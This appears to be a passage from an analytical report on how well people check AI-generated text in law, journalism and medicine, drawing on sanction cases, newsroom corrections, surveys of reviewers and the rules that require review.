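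A lawyer who counts only their own loss has less reason to check citations than one who counts everyone's. Suppose that looking up 15 citations takes half an hour and reveals any invented case, and that a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. The check then costs $150. By the break-even rule, a lawyer who counts only a $3,000 penalty should check if more than 5% of drafts contain an invented case. If only half of those drafts lead to a penalty, the threshold rises to 10%. If each one leads to a loss of $59,500, as in the Illinois case, the threshold is about 0.25%.

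The hourly rate and the checking time are invented, and few cases involve a loss as large as that one. A lawyer may also fear public embarrassment more than the fine. Still, the calculation suggests that making offenders pay the other side's fees could do more than a small penalty, because it moves the loss to the person who can prevent it.

### Which lawyers get caught

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, looked up the law firms in 114 American cases from June 2023 to early October 2025. Because some cases involved more than one firm, she counted 129 firms and public offices.

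| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| More than 25 lawyers | 11 | 8.5% |
| Government offices | 2 | 1.6% |

In 56% of the cases the inventions came from the plaintiff's side, and in 31% from the defendant's.

The 90% figure does not establish that small firms are more careless. Pfefferkorn did not compare it with small firms' share of all lawyers or of all filings, and she describes the profession as dominated by such firms, so the figure may be close to what chance would produce. Carelessness is still a plausible explanation, because a lawyer working alone has no colleague to act as a second check, and Pfefferkorn describes heavy caseloads and too little support.

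The figures also cover only the lawyers who got caught. Large firms may make fewer of these errors, or resolve more of them before a judge writes a decision. The Sullivan & Cromwell case, which came after Pfefferkorn's count, shows that a large firm with a written policy can still fail to check a filing, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

### Error rates of legal research tools

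Lawyers may trust a specialised research tool more than a general chatbot. *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, 2025), the best-known test of such tools, found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library. It tested products from Lexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw. Some of the makers had advertised their products as free of hallucinations.

These findings are about products on sale in 2024 and should not be used as today's error rate. "Hallucination" in that paper includes incorrect or misleading answers as well as imaginary cases, so a lawyer who read 33% as the share of invented citations would overestimate that danger, even for 2024.

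Newer evidence comes mainly from court cases, which show that errors still occur but not how often. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, an appointed defence lawyer had drafted two briefs with Westlaw's CoCounsel. Every case in them was real, but three quotations were invented and the briefs misstated what two of the cases had decided. Vaquill found 117 American entries in the database that involved a lawyer and named a tool. About half named ChatGPT, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. Nobody can rank the tools from these numbers without knowing how many lawyers use each one.

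Models have improved a great deal since 2024. The model in Lijo's experiment made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. However, those briefs contained financial figures it could look up, and a question about the law of an unfamiliar state may be harder.

### Have penalties deterred anyone?

Some judges doubt that small penalties work. In July 2025, an Alabama court wrote that reprimands and modest fines had not deterred lawyers enough, and it removed three lawyers from a case. In March 2026, a federal appeals court wrote that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate" and ordered two lawyers to pay $15,000 each, plus their opponents' fees.

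The number of decisions rose from 14 in 2024 to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. This rise may not support the judges as much as it seems to, because many more lawyers were using AI by then. If use grew faster than the number of decisions, the average user became more careful even though the count rose. The database also can't include a lawyer who read about *Mata*, looked up every citation and filed a clean brief.

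Repeat offenders are better evidence, because they had a personal reason to change. Wilson apologised at the Mississippi hearing on 20 January 2026. On 16 and 18 March she filed papers citing nonexistent cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court, again without verifying what an AI tool had written. The Mississippi judge had not yet fined her, but she must have known the risk. In Colorado, the lead lawyer in *Coomer v. Lindell* and his firm paid $3,000 in 2025 over a brief with nearly thirty defective citations, and another $5,000 in 2026 for attributing a decision to the wrong court.

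Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case, but not all of them had ignored a penalty. One had four cases within 30 days, so he may have filed several of the briefs before any judge objected. To measure deterrence, a researcher would have to count only filings made after a lawyer's first sanction and compare the sanctioned lawyers with similar lawyers who had not been sanctioned.

The number of new decisions may have started to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. These figures include decisions about people representing themselves, many of whom have probably never heard of a lawyer being sanctioned. Charlotin attributes the apparent fall largely to better AI models and tools.

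Late additions could also explain part of the fall. The database held 712 decisions at the end of December 2025. If the quarterly figures cover all of its entries, then 944 of the 2,334 date from before 2026, and Charlotin added about a quarter of those after the year had ended. If a quarter of the decisions from July to September were still missing in November, the true figure for those months would be about 500, and there would be no fall. The count also depends on Charlotin keeping up the work, which he told Bloomberg Law in December 2025 was "starting to feel a bit too much".

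A real fall in the count might also hide a shift toward errors that are harder to find. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. Of the 19 American entries involving lawyers in late May, 14 still included at least one invented case, but invented cases are the easiest errors for a court to find. A lawyer who checks only that each case exists would avoid citing invented ones but could still misquote a real one. To find a false quotation, the lawyer, the opponent or the judge has to read the case.

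## Records from newsrooms: corrections of AI-written text

Newsrooms leave fewer public records than courts, because a newsroom that finds an error in its AI-written text decides whether to disclose it. Most of what outsiders know about these errors comes from correction notices that outlets published and from mistakes that others exposed.

### Bloomberg's three dozen corrections

Bloomberg began adding AI summaries to its articles in January 2025. By late March it had corrected at least three dozen of them, according to the New York Times report that Roush relays. Bloomberg said that 99% of its summaries met its editorial standards. Some of its journalists disputed that they could remove a summary before publication. Even if they could, this was a weak check, because Bloomberg's statement doesn't mention anyone having to approve a summary.

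The Washington Times searched Google and found at least 20 articles from which Bloomberg had removed a summary after publication. One summary had wrongly stated that the United Steelworkers union opposed a mill owner's plans. The newspaper doesn't report who noticed these errors or how long readers saw them.

If 1% of the summaries fell short and Bloomberg corrected every faulty one, 36 corrections would mean it published 3,600 summaries, or roughly 51 a day over about ten weeks. The true number was probably much higher, because Darcy reports that the summaries appeared on most stories, and even the Norwegian newspaper VG publishes about 200 articles a day. At 200 summaries a day, Bloomberg would have published 14,000, and 1% of those is 140, about four times the known corrections.

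Bloomberg published at least 36 faulty summaries, but nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how many summaries it published in total. How useful the 99% figure is depends on how Bloomberg calculated it. It could be a good estimate if experts read a random sample. But if Bloomberg subtracted the known failures from the total, it counted every summary with an unnoticed error as a success.

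Gannett, which owns USA Today, had earlier required a review of every summary before publication. It labelled the AI-written "key points" on some stories as reviewed by a journalist, according to MediaPost's *Gannett Tries AI In Bullet-Point Article Summaries*. Readers can learn from such a label that a check took place, but not how many errors such checks find.

### Releases without a check on each item

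Newsrooms could not check Apple's news summaries before readers saw them. The feature shortened news alerts on the latest iPhones and displayed them as if they came from the news organisation's own app. In December 2024, some BBC readers received a false alert that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) reports that another alert named Luke Littler as the winner of a darts final that had not yet taken place.

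The software developer Simon Willison (2024) believed that the phone itself generated the summaries. If so, no editor at Apple or the BBC could read a summary before its recipient did, or send a corrected version to the same people afterwards. The practical remedy was to change the feature or turn it off.

The BBC complained to Apple in December about false AI-written news alerts, and the correction took about a month. Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to make clear that AI had written the summaries. After further criticism, it suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. The false alerts carried the BBC's logo, so much of the damage to trust fell on the BBC, which could only complain because Apple controlled the system that produced them.

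The Washington Post conducted an internal review of its AI-generated podcasts before releasing them in December 2025. Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, reports that testers judged whether each script was fit to publish, and that between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed in three rounds of testing. The review concluded that further small changes to the instructions were unlikely to help much, but the product team recommended releasing the podcasts with a label saying they were unfinished and might contain errors.

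The failure rates probably overstate the problem, because the Post told testers to fail a script whenever they were in doubt. But even if half the failures were unjustified, at least a third of the scripts would have been unfit to publish.

Semafor's *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* reports that staff found mistakes within 48 hours of the podcasts' launch, including invented quotes and comments that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's. The Post kept the podcasts running. In TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*, its spokesperson said that companies develop digital products by releasing trial versions. A public trial can reveal problems that internal testers miss, but the Post's testers had already found that most scripts were not good enough.

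NPR's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025) reports that a note in the app advised listeners to check the podcast against its source material. Doing so would mean reading the articles that the podcast was meant to replace. Personalised episodes are also hard to correct, because when one listener reports an invented quote, the Post still has to find out who else heard it.

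### Checks that missed errors

In an early case at the technology site CNET, editing before publication missed many errors. From November 2022, CNET published 77 short explainers on personal finance, which editors outlined, drafted with an AI tool and then edited. After someone pointed out factual errors in one story, CNET audited all 77 and corrected 41 (53%), according to Tobitt's *AI in journalism* (2026), a running list of cases at the British trade publication Press Gazette. The corrections came in January 2023, so the oldest errors had stood for about two months.

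CNET's editor-in-chief said only a small number of the stories needed substantial correction. Others had incomplete company names, transposed numbers or vague wording. The 53% therefore includes stories with only minor errors, but an editor had worked on all 41 stories before publication.

Reporters can also miss errors when they check AI rewrites of their own stories. The newspaper chain McClatchy has an AI tool that rewrites its reporters' stories for different audiences, and the reporters review the new versions. In April 2026, the Sacramento Bee published a rewritten article about sexual assault allegations against the politician Eric Swalwell, in which one sentence mixed up the experiences of different women. The reporters had missed the error, according to *Erroneous AI* (2026), from the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). They presumably knew the facts better than anyone else in the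 newsroom, but they had to catch a mistake that they would not have made themselves.

The Daily Beast, an American news site, experimented with AI-written "cheats", 150-word summaries of news stories. Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that an error got past the experiment's safeguards. One error doesn't show how well the safeguards worked, because they may have stopped many others.

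Some text misses the usual checks because it comes from a supplier. In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer distributed a summer reading list in which more than half of the books did not exist, according to Fortune (2025). The freelancer who wrote the list had used AI without checking its output. Tobitt reports that the Sun-Times inserted the section without its editors reviewing it, then removed it from the electronic edition. Searching for a few of the titles would have revealed the problem.

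#### A book with 26 unsound quotations

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effect on truth, received far more editing than a news summary does. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) describes five editorial rounds over 15 months, with more than 4,000 tracked changes. Five days after the book came out in May 2026, a New York Times reporter asked for the source of one quotation. The newspaper's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* reported more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations in the sections it had reviewed. Rosenbaum later found that 26 quotations in the book did not hold up.

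Rosenbaum had used AI tools to organise research, summarise documents and refine the language. He said that crude fabrications, such as dead links and quotations with no source, were easy to catch, but those that read smoothly stayed in the text. He said the tools also altered some quotations while improving the prose.

Several of the errors would have been hard to spot by reading alone. The philosopher Lee McIntyre had written the first half of one quotation but not the second, and thought its ideas fitted his work. Another quotation was genuine, but the speaker had said it on the radio, not in the book Rosenbaum cited. An editor could discover such errors only by opening the source or asking the person quoted.

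The 4,000 changes show that the editors worked hard on the text, but not that anyone compared the quotations with their sources. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment likewise edited some replies and left the errors in. At five minutes each, one person could have checked the book's more than 400 citations in about 33 hours, a small part of 15 months.

A new edition replaces an invented quotation attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher with her actual words. Copies of the first edition that people already own still contain the invented quotation.

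### Fifty-two stories in a day

One reporter, who appears to rely heavily on AI, now produces most of the daily web stories on the business site Quartz. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under the reporter's byline on 8 October 2026 and estimated the total output at about 20,000 words a day. Most of the articles are rewrites of other outlets' work.

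If the reporter works an eight-hour day, 52 articles leave about nine minutes for each, including the time to choose the subject and publish the story. An average article of 385 words takes between one and two minutes to read. The reporter could therefore read each draft and its source once, and might notice a figure that the AI system had copied wrongly. The reporter would have little time to check whether the source itself was right.

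As a rough estimate from Lijo's model, if finding an error takes five minutes on average, a reporter who spends half of the nine minutes checking will find about 60% of the errors, while one who spends a single minute will find 18%. Nobody outside Quartz knows which case is closer to the truth, or whether someone else also reads the drafts. The site also gives no email address for the reporter, which makes it harder for readers to report mistakes.

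For *The GenAI Catch-22*, Reisjå and Løvlie (2026) interviewed managers and journalists at four large Norwegian news organisations before and after the 2025 election. At the newspaper Dagbladet, an AI tool turns a foreign article into a draft within seconds, and a manager praised staff who produced three such stories in an evening alongside their other work. All four organisations required a person to approve AI-generated text before publication. Managers at Dagbladet and VG nevertheless said their organisations needed to tolerate more AI errors, while a manager at the broadcaster TV2 said two or three errors per story would be unacceptable.

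Reisjå and Løvlie argue that heavy use of AI may also weaken the expertise journalists need to check its output. A reporter who no longer researches background material may become worse at noticing errors in it. This is plausible, but the study relied on 13 interviews with nine people and did not measure anyone's ability to find errors.

Three cases give clearer evidence that some text goes out unread. In May 2026, the Telegraph published an article containing a chatbot's offer of two extra subheadings. In July, Bristol Live left a chatbot's closing remarks at the end of a Facebook post, where users noticed them. An article on the website Space Daily began with "Now I have all the verified sources I need." Readers can see without specialist knowledge that these sentences don't belong, so probably nobody read the final versions before release, or nobody read them attentively. The Telegraph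 removed the chatbot's paragraph shortly after publication, and Bristol Live deleted the closing remarks.

### Who finds the errors, and how long they last

Tobitt had updated Press Gazette's list to 13 October 2026. It covers several kinds of failure, from invented quotations to people who sell articles under false names:

| Case | Who noticed | How long it stood | What the publisher did |
|---|---|---|---|
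| New York Times: AI summary presented as a politician's words | Not reported | More than two weeks | Substituted a real quotation and added a note |
| New York Times: book review with language from a Guardian review | A reader | About two months | Added a note and dropped the reviewer |
| Science: article by someone impersonating a journalist | Staff, after the real journalist posted warnings | Three months | Removed the article and left a note |
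| Cleveland.com: story under the name of a reporter who had not written it | The reporter | About a week | Changed the byline and added a note |
| Harper's Bazaar, Dutch edition: wrong descriptions of novels | The author of one of them | Not reported | Removed, corrected and republished the article |
| Berlingske, Denmark: invented quotations and experts | Not reported | Not reported | Removed seven paragraphs and corrected two quotations |

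In four of the six cases, the first person known to have noticed the problem had special knowledge of the subject or had seen the copied text elsewhere. The novelist knew the plot of his own book, and the Cleveland reporter knew she had been on her honeymoon. Ordinary readers of those articles had little chance of spotting the problem. This limits how far a publisher can rely on complaints to find problems, especially in text that doesn't name anyone.

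The Cleveland.com story came from a desk that uses AI tools and has staff to review the output. Its editor had advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist" to turn reporters' notes into articles with a chatbot and then fact-check them, according to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). Someone fact-checking an article may not think to check the name at the top.

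Removing an article doesn't always remove its copies. OpenAI found accounts operated from Iran that had placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under false names. One Florida newspaper took its article down, but apparently the same text was still on another Florida newspaper's site when Tobitt wrote about it.

In December 2026, the Washington Sun announced that it had found several recent stories that broke its ban on writing with AI. It removed some and rewrote parts of others, as Editor and Publisher's *Washington Sun removes, updates articles that improperly used AI* (2026) reports. The announcement doesn't establish that the stories contained factual errors, and the same is true of several of Tobitt's cases. The Financial Times, for example, added a disclaimer to a professor's column because he had used AI to shorten it. The number of entries in Tobitt's list is therefore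 a poor estimate of the number of errors, even among the discovered cases.

### Audits that sample published text

An audit avoids some of these problems by choosing articles without waiting for a complaint. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text, labelled 5.2% of them as AI-generated and another 4% as a mixture of human and AI writing.

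The researchers then checked 100 of the AI-labelled articles and 100 of the human-labelled ones by hand. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. Typical errors included invented quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 32% to 51% and 2% to 11%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

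If the checked articles were typical, the collection contained about 4,000 AI-generated articles with a hallucinated claim, all from a single summer. Press Gazette's list covers almost four years and describes a few dozen incidents, some involving many articles. Its entries come mostly from well-known titles, while Russell and colleagues found AI text far more often in small newspapers. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles from papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% of those from larger ones. A local newspaper with few readers is less likely to have its errors exposed.

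By the same calculation, about 8,500 human-labelled articles also contained a false claim of this kind. Their rate was much lower, but there were 17 times as many of them.

The audit can't show that AI caused the whole difference between 41% and 5%. Small newspapers with few editors use more AI, and might make more mistakes even without it. Pangram may also detect unedited AI text more easily than a draft that an editor has thoroughly rewritten. In that case, the audit counted some well-checked AI articles as human-written, and the 41% mainly describes poorly checked ones. False alarms are a smaller concern, because an independent test found that Pangram wrongly flagged only 0.08% of human texts. Some of the audit paper's authors work for the company that makes Pangram.

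Readers would have had trouble making the same comparison. In a separate sample of 200 articles that the software had flagged, only seven disclosed the use of AI.

A much larger audit covers summaries that readers request from their web browsers, with no publisher involved. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of 13,777 news articles, made by Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. An AI model compared each summary sentence with the original article and rated 82.8% as fully supported.

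Of the other 17.2% of sentences, some contradicted the article, while others contained information that the article neither supported nor contradicted, which may have been correct background. A rate per sentence can make a summary look safer than it is. If each sentence in a five-sentence summary had an independent 82.8% chance of being supported, only 39% of such summaries would be fully supported. For 99% of them to be fully supported, about 99.8% of the sentences would have to be supported. Bloomberg's 99% applies to whole summaries, so it is not directly comparable with the browsers' 82.8%.

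### Fewer corrections can mean less checking

A newsroom can have a low correction rate because it finds few of its errors. Suppose two newsrooms each publish 1,000 AI summaries, 50 of which contain an error. The first rereads all its summaries after publication, finds 40 of the errors and publishes corrections for them, a rate of 4%. The second waits for complaints and publishes five corrections, a rate of 0.5%. The second seems eight times as accurate by this measure, but it has left 45 faulty summaries uncorrected, compared with 10 at the first.

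After one story drew public criticism, CNET audited all its AI-written stories and corrected 41. A full check also found more problems than were already known in a blog by Peter Vandermeersch, former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC. He had realised in late 2025 that two posts contained AI-generated quotes, but did not correct them. An NRC journalist then checked all 53 posts and found quotes he could not verify in 15 of them. Before that check, the blog's record of corrections would have looked better than CNET's.

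An outlet can also fix an error without publishing a correction. CJR reports that when someone noticed the mistake in the Sacramento Bee's article, the newspaper deleted the line and published no correction, apparently against McClatchy's own policy. A McClatchy executive said the newspaper made the change because of doubt about which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. The deletion improved the article for later readers, but earlier readers had no notice to find, and a count of corrections would miss the error.

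Publishers have reasons to avoid issuing corrections. In the experiment by Freitag and colleagues, a broadcaster lost more trust by retracting a story than by staying silent. A Washington Post editor mentioned a political risk in messages that Tani quotes. Days before the podcasts came out, the White House had launched a website attacking journalists, including for stories with corrections attached. If advertisers, politicians or managers hold each correction against an outlet, the easiest way for it to improve its record is to stop looking for errors.

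A count is more useful when the outlet also reports how many items it checked and how it chose them. Under the statistical rule Lijo uses, Bloomberg could support its 99% figure if careful checkers found no faults in about 300 randomly chosen summaries. Errors that editors find before release belong in the record too. In a newsroom study, *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), editors reviewing short news videos logged 11 major problems that came from AI and four that came from people. Each one meant filming the whole video again. None of these problems would appear in a list of published corrections, although they show that the review caught errors and how much work the repairs took.

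A newsroom with two separate sources of error reports can also estimate how many errors both have missed. Suppose auditors find 40 errors in a month's summaries, and readers independently report 10, eight of which the auditors also found. The auditors found 80% of the errors that readers reported. If they found the same share of all errors, the summaries contained about 50, and both groups missed about eight of them. The estimate will be too low if both groups tend to notice obvious mistakes, such as a misspelt name, and overlook plausible ones, such as an invented quotation that sounds like its supposed speaker.

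## Surveys of reviewers and the rules that require review

A list of corrections doesn't show how carefully anyone read the drafts before release. Researchers can ask the people who read them, and recent surveys cover doctors, lawyers and journalists. But most of the questions are about whether people use AI and what they think of it, and few are about checking its output.

### What doctors report

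The most detailed answers come from British general practitioners (GPs). *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 GPs, conducted through an online network for doctors. All its figures on errors come from the 141 who were using an ambient scribe. Of the 2,855 GPs invited by email, 21% completed the survey. The other 402 respondents came through an advertisement on the network's homepage, and nobody knows how many people saw it.

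Among the scribe users, 32% said they found errors often or always, and 57% said they corrected errors often or almost always. It seems odd that the second figure is higher, but some GPs may have counted every change they made, including changes of wording. Neither figure shows how many GPs read every note, because a GP who signs notes unread could truthfully report rarely finding or correcting errors.

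The wording of another question causes a similar problem. The option for rating the scribe's notes as good described them as "better than standard medical documentation, requiring minimal revision", which combines two judgements. That option was chosen by 55% of GPs, yet 41% of the same group said they corrected nearly all of their notes. Some of the GPs who correct nearly all of their notes may regard those corrections as minimal.

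The earlier figure of 40% of British GPs using a scribe comes from *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 598 GPs. Men and younger doctors were over-represented. In the sample, 73% were under 45, compared with about 57% of GPs in England. More than 60% of respondents saw a risk of inaccuracies and errors, and more than 65% endorsed safety benefits, such as fewer errors and omissions. A GP can believe both, since handwritten and typed notes contain mistakes too. Current users saw less risk than GPs who had stopped using a scribe or never started, perhaps because experience reassured them or because GPs with doubts had stopped using scribes.

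Neither paper reports how long GPs take to check a note, and estimates from elsewhere vary sixfold. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates that reading 248 drafts would take 3.1 hours, or 45 seconds each. This figure is based on ordinary reading speed and includes no time to compare the draft with anything. Clinicians using the Swedish scribe spent a median of about 84 seconds editing a note, while clinicians in simulations averaged 4.5 minutes.

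The largest group of scribe users in Blease and colleagues' survey saw 26 to 30 patients a day. A GP who saw 28 patients and used a scribe for each would spend 21 minutes a day checking notes at the lowest estimate, 39 minutes at the middle one and just over two hours at the highest.

### Lawyers and journalists

Many surveys of lawyers come from companies that sell to them. Legal Cheek's *Lawyers are using AI despite lacking trust in it, research finds* (2026) reports a survey of more than 250 legal professionals by Paragon Legal, a recruitment firm. Two-thirds had needed to override or correct AI output, but that could mean once or every day, so the figure doesn't measure how often they check it. Only one in five placed high trust in AI-generated legal work, and 58% would not feel comfortable submitting an AI-drafted document to a court or regulator.

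Paragon also concluded that nearly all in-house legal departments rely on attorneys to validate AI output before submission, according to ABA Journal's *Nearly half of in-house legal professionals report internal conflict because of AI*. This finding doesn't show how carefully the attorneys check, such as whether they look up the citations or skim the conclusion.

The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by 8am, a legal technology company. In the survey, 43% said their firm had no formal AI policy and no plans for one, and only 9% said it had a written policy that it enforced. More than half (54%) worked at firms that offered no training in responsible AI use and had no plans to. The Sullivan & Cromwell motion, with its invented authorities, shows that a written policy doesn't guarantee a check.

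*AI Adoption by UK Journalists and their Newsrooms* (Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher, 2025) has the best sample of journalists, though it is now two years old. It surveyed a broadly representative group of 1,004 British journalists between August and November 2024. One in ten used AI at least monthly to write first drafts, and 16% used it for parts of articles such as headlines. Of those surveyed, 44% said their main outlet had guidelines on human oversight of AI, and 32% said it provided training. Some of those who didn't report guidelines may have been unaware that their outlet had them.

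More than half of the journalists (57%) were extremely concerned about AI's effect on accuracy, but those who used AI every day were much less worried. As with the GPs, it is hard to tell whether daily use had taught them that the tools were reliable or had made them complacent. Newer industry surveys mostly measure how many journalists use AI. *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026) describes one by the media company Cision, in which a fifth of nearly 1,900 respondents in 19 markets said they did not use AI, down from a third a year earlier.

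### Why people probably overstate their checking

Signing notes unread is a breach of a doctor's professional duty, so some doctors will overstate how often they read them, even in an anonymous survey. People who volunteer for a survey about scribes may also be more interested in the tools, and read their output more closely, than colleagues who don't respond.

Honest reviewers can also misjudge how well they review, because they don't know about the errors they missed. Most of the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment trusted the drafts even after missing errors in them. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of research on clinical dictation software, notes that independent evaluations have found higher error rates than users perceive.

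The records from clinics are consistent with what doctors say about editing. Physicians in the Davis pilot changed something in about 85% of the notes for which Taylor had edit data, so it is believable that many GPs often correct their drafts. A claim to have read a whole note carefully is much harder to verify. Researchers could test it by asking clinicians how they check and comparing their answers with computer logs of how long each draft stayed open. The logs can't prove that somebody read a note, but a long note that was open for only three seconds almost certainly went unread.

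### What guidance on AI scribes requires

Official guidance on scribes relies heavily on this unmeasured check. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 English-language documents from governments, regulators and health systems. Those that cover scribes treat AI-generated text as provisional until a clinician has reviewed and approved it.

Once the clinician approves the text, it counts as the clinician's own record, whether approval came after three seconds or after five minutes of checking. Atiku calls this convention the *drafting fiction*, using "fiction" as in "legal fiction", not to accuse anyone of deceit.

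The documents use the convention for different purposes:

| Issuer | What the document promises or requires |
|---|---|
| Royal Devon, an English hospital trust | Clinicians "always review the notes" |
| Ontario's privacy commissioner | Software flags unreviewed notes and blocks their disclosure until someone has verified them |
| Shared Health Manitoba | Notes carry a label naming the scribe that generated them |
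| Australasian Institute of Digital Health | The clinician confirms that the information is "true, accurate, and complete" |

Ontario's rule comes closest to a technical gate, because an unreviewed note can't leave the clinic. But the software can only record that a clinician clicked to approve it.

None of these instructions defines an adequate check. A clinician could compare the note with memory, the transcript, the recording or the patient's own account, and each comparison would find different errors. A clinician who relies only on memory may not notice that the note omits a symptom they have also forgotten. Few of the documents indicate how long a careful review should take or how a clinic should protect time for it. The GP with 28 patients would have to find between 21 minutes and two hours for review.

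The detail is missing even though the risks are known. The Australian safety commission warns that scribes can invent a diagnosis, and a Welsh health board warns that they can change "does" to "does not". A testing centre in south-west England found errors in the summaries from every product it tried. It also found that accuracy changed as suppliers updated their software, so a way of checking that works now may miss new kinds of error after an update.

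The guidance is also vague about correcting errors after release. Atiku found that it rarely specifies when an omission or an invented finding becomes an incident that staff must report. Without such a threshold, one clinic might report every wrong dose, while another might correct the record without reporting the error.

Only 13 of the 74 documents address scribes or AI-generated clinical notes directly. The other 61 cover related subjects, including 21 on medical devices and AI software, and many never mention scribes. Atiku used these 61 to interpret the 13, so the finding about draft status doesn't rest on 74 separate statements of the same rule.

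The study also depends on one person's judgement. Atiku did all the coding and removed 344 of the 714 initial classifications after rereading the sources. Atiku published the removals, which makes the analysis easier to check, but a second reader might have made different choices. The search excluded advice from bodies without regulatory powers, such as the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners, and that advice might include practical instructions on how to check a note. The study also can't show what clinics do, and some may already set aside time for review without official instructions to do so.

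### Laws and court rules

Legislators and courts have imposed a duty to check AI output in several ways. Some rules require a person to review the text, some require a person to vouch for the result, and one lets the publisher either review the text or label it.

#### The lawyer's certification

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which long predates AI drafting and remains in force, requires lawyers to certify the legal arguments in a filing after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", as does its Tennessee counterpart. The certification applies again when a lawyer later argues from the filing, so a lawyer who learns that a cited case is invented cannot keep relying on it.

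The rule requires a reasonable inquiry, which a judge assesses afterwards, but it doesn't require a lawyer to look up every case. Judges have had little patience with lawyers who made no inquiry. White & Case's *Verify, Guide, Train* (2026), a law firm's review of recent decisions, concludes that AI has not changed the lawyer's burden. Professional bodies agree. D.C. Bar guidance holds the lawyer responsible for verifying the final output however the work was done. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) allows the amount of checking to depend on the tool and the task, which fits the break-even rule but lets a busy lawyer decide that a quick look is enough.

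Florida adopted a more specific rule on 28 May 2026, when its Supreme Court amended the state's rule on signatures in *In re* (2026), No. SC2026-0673. Anyone who signs a court document must represent that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", and courts may penalise a false representation. The rule took effect on 15 June and also covers people without a lawyer, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026).

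The court also replaced differing local orders, some of which had required filers to disclose their use of AI, as Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026) explains. The new duty is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the brief, so lawyers can't avoid it by hiding their use of AI and don't have to work out whether a spelling checker counts as AI.

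The Florida wording defines the check better than Rule 11 does, because the surest way to sign truthfully is to look up each case. It is less clear whether a lawyer who cites a real case but misstates the ruling has cited it "accurately". Courts will have to settle this, since errors seem to be shifting towards false statements about real cases.

#### Clinical records in Texas

Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since 1 September 2025, allows health care practitioners to use AI for diagnosis only if they review all AI-generated records under the Texas Medical Board's standards and tell patients about the AI, according to Medical Economics.

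The law's wording concerns diagnosis, so it may not apply to an ordinary AI scribe, which writes up a conversation without proposing a diagnosis. Some health care attorneys nevertheless read the law to cover any note that AI helped produce. A cautious clinic would follow that reading, which adds little work because its clinicians already have to approve their notes.

#### News articles in New York

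As introduced, New York's FAIR News Act would have required news organisations to label AI-generated content and have a person review it before publication, according to a February 2026 PYMNTS report.

The second requirement appears to be missing from the bill that passed. New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025) reproduces the opening of successive versions. The first two list a section on the oversight of AI systems, but in the latest, only transparency requirements and enforcement follow the definitions. The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026) likewise describes a duty to notify readers. The Senate passed the bill by 53 votes to 7 and the Assembly by 130 to 1.

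The bill needed Governor Kathy Hochul's signature and could have become law as early as autumn 2026, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*. On 20 November, Hochul vetoed a separate bill that would have made AI platforms warn users about inaccurate answers, saying it might conflict with free-speech protections (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Opponents could raise a similar objection to compulsory labels on news. Even if the act were signed, its labels would probably show that AI had written an article without ensuring that an editor had read it.

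#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and ignore or override the system's output. The article rarely requires anyone to approve an output before use. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in camera footage, where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

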